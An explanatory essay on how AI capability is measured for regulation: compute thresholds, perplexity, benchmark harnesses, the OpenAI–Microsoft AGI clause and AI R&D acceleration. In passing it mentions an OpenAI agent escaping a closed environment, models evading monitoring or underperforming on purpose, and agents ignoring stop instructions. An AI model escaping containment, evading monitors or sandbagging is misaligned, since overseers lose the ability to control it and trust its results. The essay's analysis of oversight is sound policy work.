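Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens of training text, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take

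6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", so this developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer could then argue that its model doesn't pose the risks the Act addresses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26, which this model doesn't reach.

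A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, which leaves time to prepare. Measuring compute doesn't require getting the model's best performance, and the model can't change the result by doing badly on purpose. But compute is a poor guide to ability when developers keep finding more efficient methods. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of that year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the state of the art. The state laws may still cover Anthropic as a company if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but some of their duties apply to particular models.

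Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below the European threshold as well. Better harnesses add to the problem because they can raise a model's performance without further training.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This is a closer stand-in for ability than compute is. If a model gives every token that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes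 a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further and called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They described perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

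Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes the data but objects that perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which feedback teaches the model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

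Kaplan also thinks developers could make their perplexity look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models to misbehave. He works for a competitor and is relying on his own company's index, but OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Models also split text into tokens differently, which makes perplexity hard to compare between companies.

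Kaplan would track three things alongside perplexity: overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each needs its own test, so his proposal loses much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

### Lists of dangerous abilities

AI companies usually name the abilities they are worried about in their safety frameworks and set a threshold for each. For example, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over its hacking skills. These thresholds are more closely related to harm than compute is.

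Whether testing reveals a dangerous ability depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* summarises an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who says that safety policies often fail to specify how much compute testers should use to look for dangerous abilities. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, ten attempts have only about a 10% chance of revealing the ability, while 500 have about a 99% chance. Two testers could follow the same policy, use different amounts of compute and reach opposite conclusions. Brown's example of an ability that took a lot of compute to bring out is GPT-5.5's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points.

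The company also writes the list, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The audit that Aguilera Briones proposed for definitions of AGI would be just as useful here.

### A line at 80%

Suppose a law required safeguards for any model that scored at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, so whether the law applied to it would depend on which result the regulator used. A developer that wanted to avoid the requirement would submit the lower score, which would be accurate. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on harmless games, but scores on a hacking test could depend on the harness in the same way.

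Lawmakers could require everyone to test with the same harness. That would make scores comparable, but the harness might be very different from the products people use, and it would become outdated. Lawmakers could instead count the highest score anyone obtains, which would usually be closer to what the model can do. But a model could then reach the legal threshold months after its release because an outsider had built a better harness, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the developer or the outsider had to provide the safeguards.

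A warning line would probably help more than either. If a developer had to retest a model with better tools once it reached 60% in the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% would have triggered a retest and led to the higher score. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was also too low, but it would not have triggered a retest.

### "High-impact capabilities" in European law

The EU AI Act uses compute and other criteria to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which it defines as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider. Some concern size, such as parameters, data and compute. Others concern reach, and the Act presumes a high impact when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. One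 concerns ability directly and covers benchmarks, the number of tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and its access to tools.

The Annex doesn't state how much each criterion counts. A new model might match the leading one on 17 of the 18 ADeLe scales, which rate what tasks demand, but be far behind on the other. If the law required a match on every scale, a developer could avoid the duties by leaving a model weak at something harmless. If a match on one scale were enough, the law could cover a program that only does chemistry.

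The standard also rises as the leading models improve. A model that led the field in 2024 doesn't match the leaders of 2026, but it can still help a criminal as much as it ever could. The compute presumption keeps some of these older models covered by the law, which is a good reason to have both the standard and the presumption.

Researchers in Europe are working on better measures. Hernández-Orallo, who helped to create ADeLe, sits on the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office, the body that oversees these rules. The panel can alert the office to models that may pose serious risks. The office also led a paper in *Science* on proportionality in evaluating AI risks. A profile of abilities would suit Annex XIII better than a single benchmark, but somebody would still have to decide which profiles count. For now, regulators use compute instead. The Act describes a general-purpose model as one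 with "significant generality", and the Commission's 2025 guidelines identify such models mainly by whether they took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video.

A single index would be simpler to write into law but would leave doubtful cases. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a margin of error from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, regulators could not tell from this score whether the model was above or below it.

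Many countries adopt thresholds that others wrote. Aguilera Briones calls these countries "definition-takers", citing Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive 1.12% of global AI investment. A country in that position can't easily develop its own tests for everything, but it can still afford to employ a few people who understand an imported threshold well enough to dispute it.

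### The contract that turned on AGI

From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and for years OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). The 2023 contract reportedly included a $100 billion profit test, which at least gave the parties a number to measure against.

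In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but that an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Under the announced terms (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end on confirmation or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would use.

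The panel could protect Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI, but it had nothing to verify if OpenAI didn't make one. That mattered little while OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. In a safety rule, where a declaration burdens the company that makes it, the same arrangement would leave the decision to the party with the most reason to delay.

A further agreement in April 2026 removed most of the terms that depended on AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes this to mean the clause is dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the published terms don't show whether the panel still has any function. Brockman's remark in September that AGI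 no longer triggers anything in the contract supports Willison's reading.

The companies largely solved their problem by using dates instead of AGI, since anyone can check whether it is 2030. Safety rules can't rely on dates, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

Courts may also have to decide what counts as AGI. Fletcher and Khan describe a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman which claims that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. To rule on that claim, a judge would have to choose among definitions that researchers haven't agreed on.

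### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting such a speed-up. On 5 November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

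Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Google DeepMind had reported the opposite about itself in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but the lab's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation. But The News International reported that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

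Both companies could be right, since one may be getting more out of AI than the other, but their reports are hard to compare. METR looked at well-specified tasks, which models do best, while DeepMind used its own index. DeepMind was also reporting on itself. METR is an outside organisation, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

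The choice of scale can also make the same results look like different rates of progress. If a model's error rate falls from 20% to 10% in one year and to 5% in the next, its score rises by ten points and then by five. Progress seems to have halved when measured by the score, but could equally well be steady when measured by the error rate, which halved both times. Similarly, Epoch AI found in public data that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, while a METR measure based on how long a task takes people sped up by 40% in October of that year.

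Safeguards take time to build, so Anthropic was sensible to act on a forecast. But outsiders can't check a forecast against a test score, and another company with the same evidence could predict less capability and do nothing.

### From a missing framework to late safeguards

Burnell and colleagues write that today's AI tools are "often underestimated or overhyped", and that the lack of a clear framework risks hindering governance. People who worry mainly about underestimation can turn this into an argument:

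1. Researchers have no agreed framework for recognising an intelligence that differs from ours.
2. Without one, testers rely on tests and set-ups designed for people or for earlier models.
3. These tests underestimate what new systems can do.
4. Safeguards start only when someone recognises an ability.
5. Safeguards therefore start too late.

There is good evidence for the first premise, because the same system can count as intelligent under one proposed definition but not another. The second premise is also largely true. Measures such as universal intelligence avoid the human standard, but no regulator could use them in their present form.

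The evidence for the third premise is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when OpenAI changed the harness, but other models with very high benchmark scores couldn't meet Epoch AI's standards for its own staff's work. Sol's earlier low scores also came from the harness discarding its reasoning, which even a perfect definition of intelligence would not have prevented. The argument applies much better to abilities that nobody looked for, such as recognising a patient's race from X-rays.

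The fourth premise is true of lists of dangerous abilities, but a compute threshold works even if nobody knows what a model can do. Incidents can also trigger safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its agents escaped from a closed environment.

METR's criticism of the August risk report is the closest thing to direct evidence for this conclusion. If METR is right, a company published too low an estimate of something its safety policy depended on, even with full access to its own models. That doesn't show that the lack of an agreed measure caused the error. It is also hard to find a case in which a dispute over the meaning of intelligence clearly delayed a safeguard and somebody came to harm.

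Tests sometimes overestimate an AI system's capability and sometimes underestimate it, and when a new system arrives we often don't know which. Some safeguards will therefore come too late and others will be unnecessary. How much this matters depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

### The cost of false alarms

A needless delay keeps a useful model from doctors, programmers and the people who defend computer networks. It also takes up the time of scarce testers, and after repeated false alarms people learn to ignore the next one. A company that stops on its own may fall behind others that don't. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is one reason it wants shared rules.

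False alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose 2 models in every 100 have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 90% of those models and 10% of the rest. For every 100 models tested, it will flag on average 1.8 dangerous ones and 9.8 harmless ones, so about five alarms in six will be false. Counting only a model's best score from several attempts adds more false alarms. If the threshold is 80% on a test with 200 questions, a model that gets 78% right in the long run has about a 27% chance of reaching it on one attempt, and about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts with fresh questions.

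It may still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, delaying it makes sense when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a needless delay.

In the example, an alarm raises *p* from 2% to about 16%. If the harm would be 20 times as bad as a needless delay, a delay is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 5%, so the company should stop. If the harm would be only twice as bad, *p* would have to exceed 33%, so the company should carry on. People who accept the same test result can therefore disagree about what to do if they weigh the harm against the delay differently, and better measurement won't resolve that disagreement.

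How low a regulator can set a trigger also depends on what the company must do after an alarm. A false alarm harms a company much less if it only requires another week of tests than if it forces the company to cancel a release, so the trigger for more tests can be much lower.

### Does oversight need a theory of intelligence?

Many people think AI oversight should not depend on a theory of intelligence, just as food inspectors do not need a theory of nutrition to recall a contaminated batch. They think it should deal with specific risks, learn from incidents and make society harder to damage.

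In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how quickly it affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capability. They want to reform institutions, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, backups protect a hospital from an attack whether the hacker is a person, a weak model or a superintelligence.

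People who prefer the term "transformative AI" also want to measure effects. Ben Mann of Anthropic would count the jobs an AI could get hired for, weighted by pay. We would learn more about the economy from this than from arguing over general intelligence, but it could miss a system that does harm without doing anyone's job. Other critics, such as Goldfeder and colleagues, want to drop AGI as a goal. A regulator could agree with them and still test AI systems for hacking ability.

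Overseers also need to know more than how capable a system is, because two equally intelligent agents could differ greatly in how often they ignore an instruction to stop. Burnell and colleagues list propensities separately as something to evaluate, meaning what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. They add that tests of cognitive ability can't replace tests of the work a system will do once deployed.

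All this makes a strong case that oversight doesn't need to wait for a theory of intelligence, but the case is weaker for abilities nobody has listed. A regulator listing the risks of diagnostic software would probably not have included recognising race from an X-ray. Researchers looked for that ability only because some models were making more mistakes with Black patients. Watching results can uncover an unlisted ability, but only after some patients have received worse care. That may be tolerable when each harm is small and hospitals can correct the fault, but it is a bad way to learn about an ability that could do enormous damage the first time a system uses it.

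Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) tries to cover both cases. It calls for resilience and better preparation for incidents, but also for governments to test the most advanced models before release, partly because "their capabilities may be novel". To decide which models are the most advanced, a government needs some measure of broad capability. The measure can be rough, because it is used only to choose which models deserve an open-ended search, and a false alarm leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary search. Even so, a measure based entirely on human abilities could overlook a system that was weak at most of what people do and very strong at something else.

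The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that a vague boundary matters more as one gets closer to it. A captain who knows only that a reef lies somewhere in a two-mile strip can ignore the uncertainty from a hundred miles away, but not from three. If a law set its threshold at 155 on Epoch's index, nobody would need a better measure to clear a model that scored 120. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, so whether the law applied to it would depend on the margin of error.
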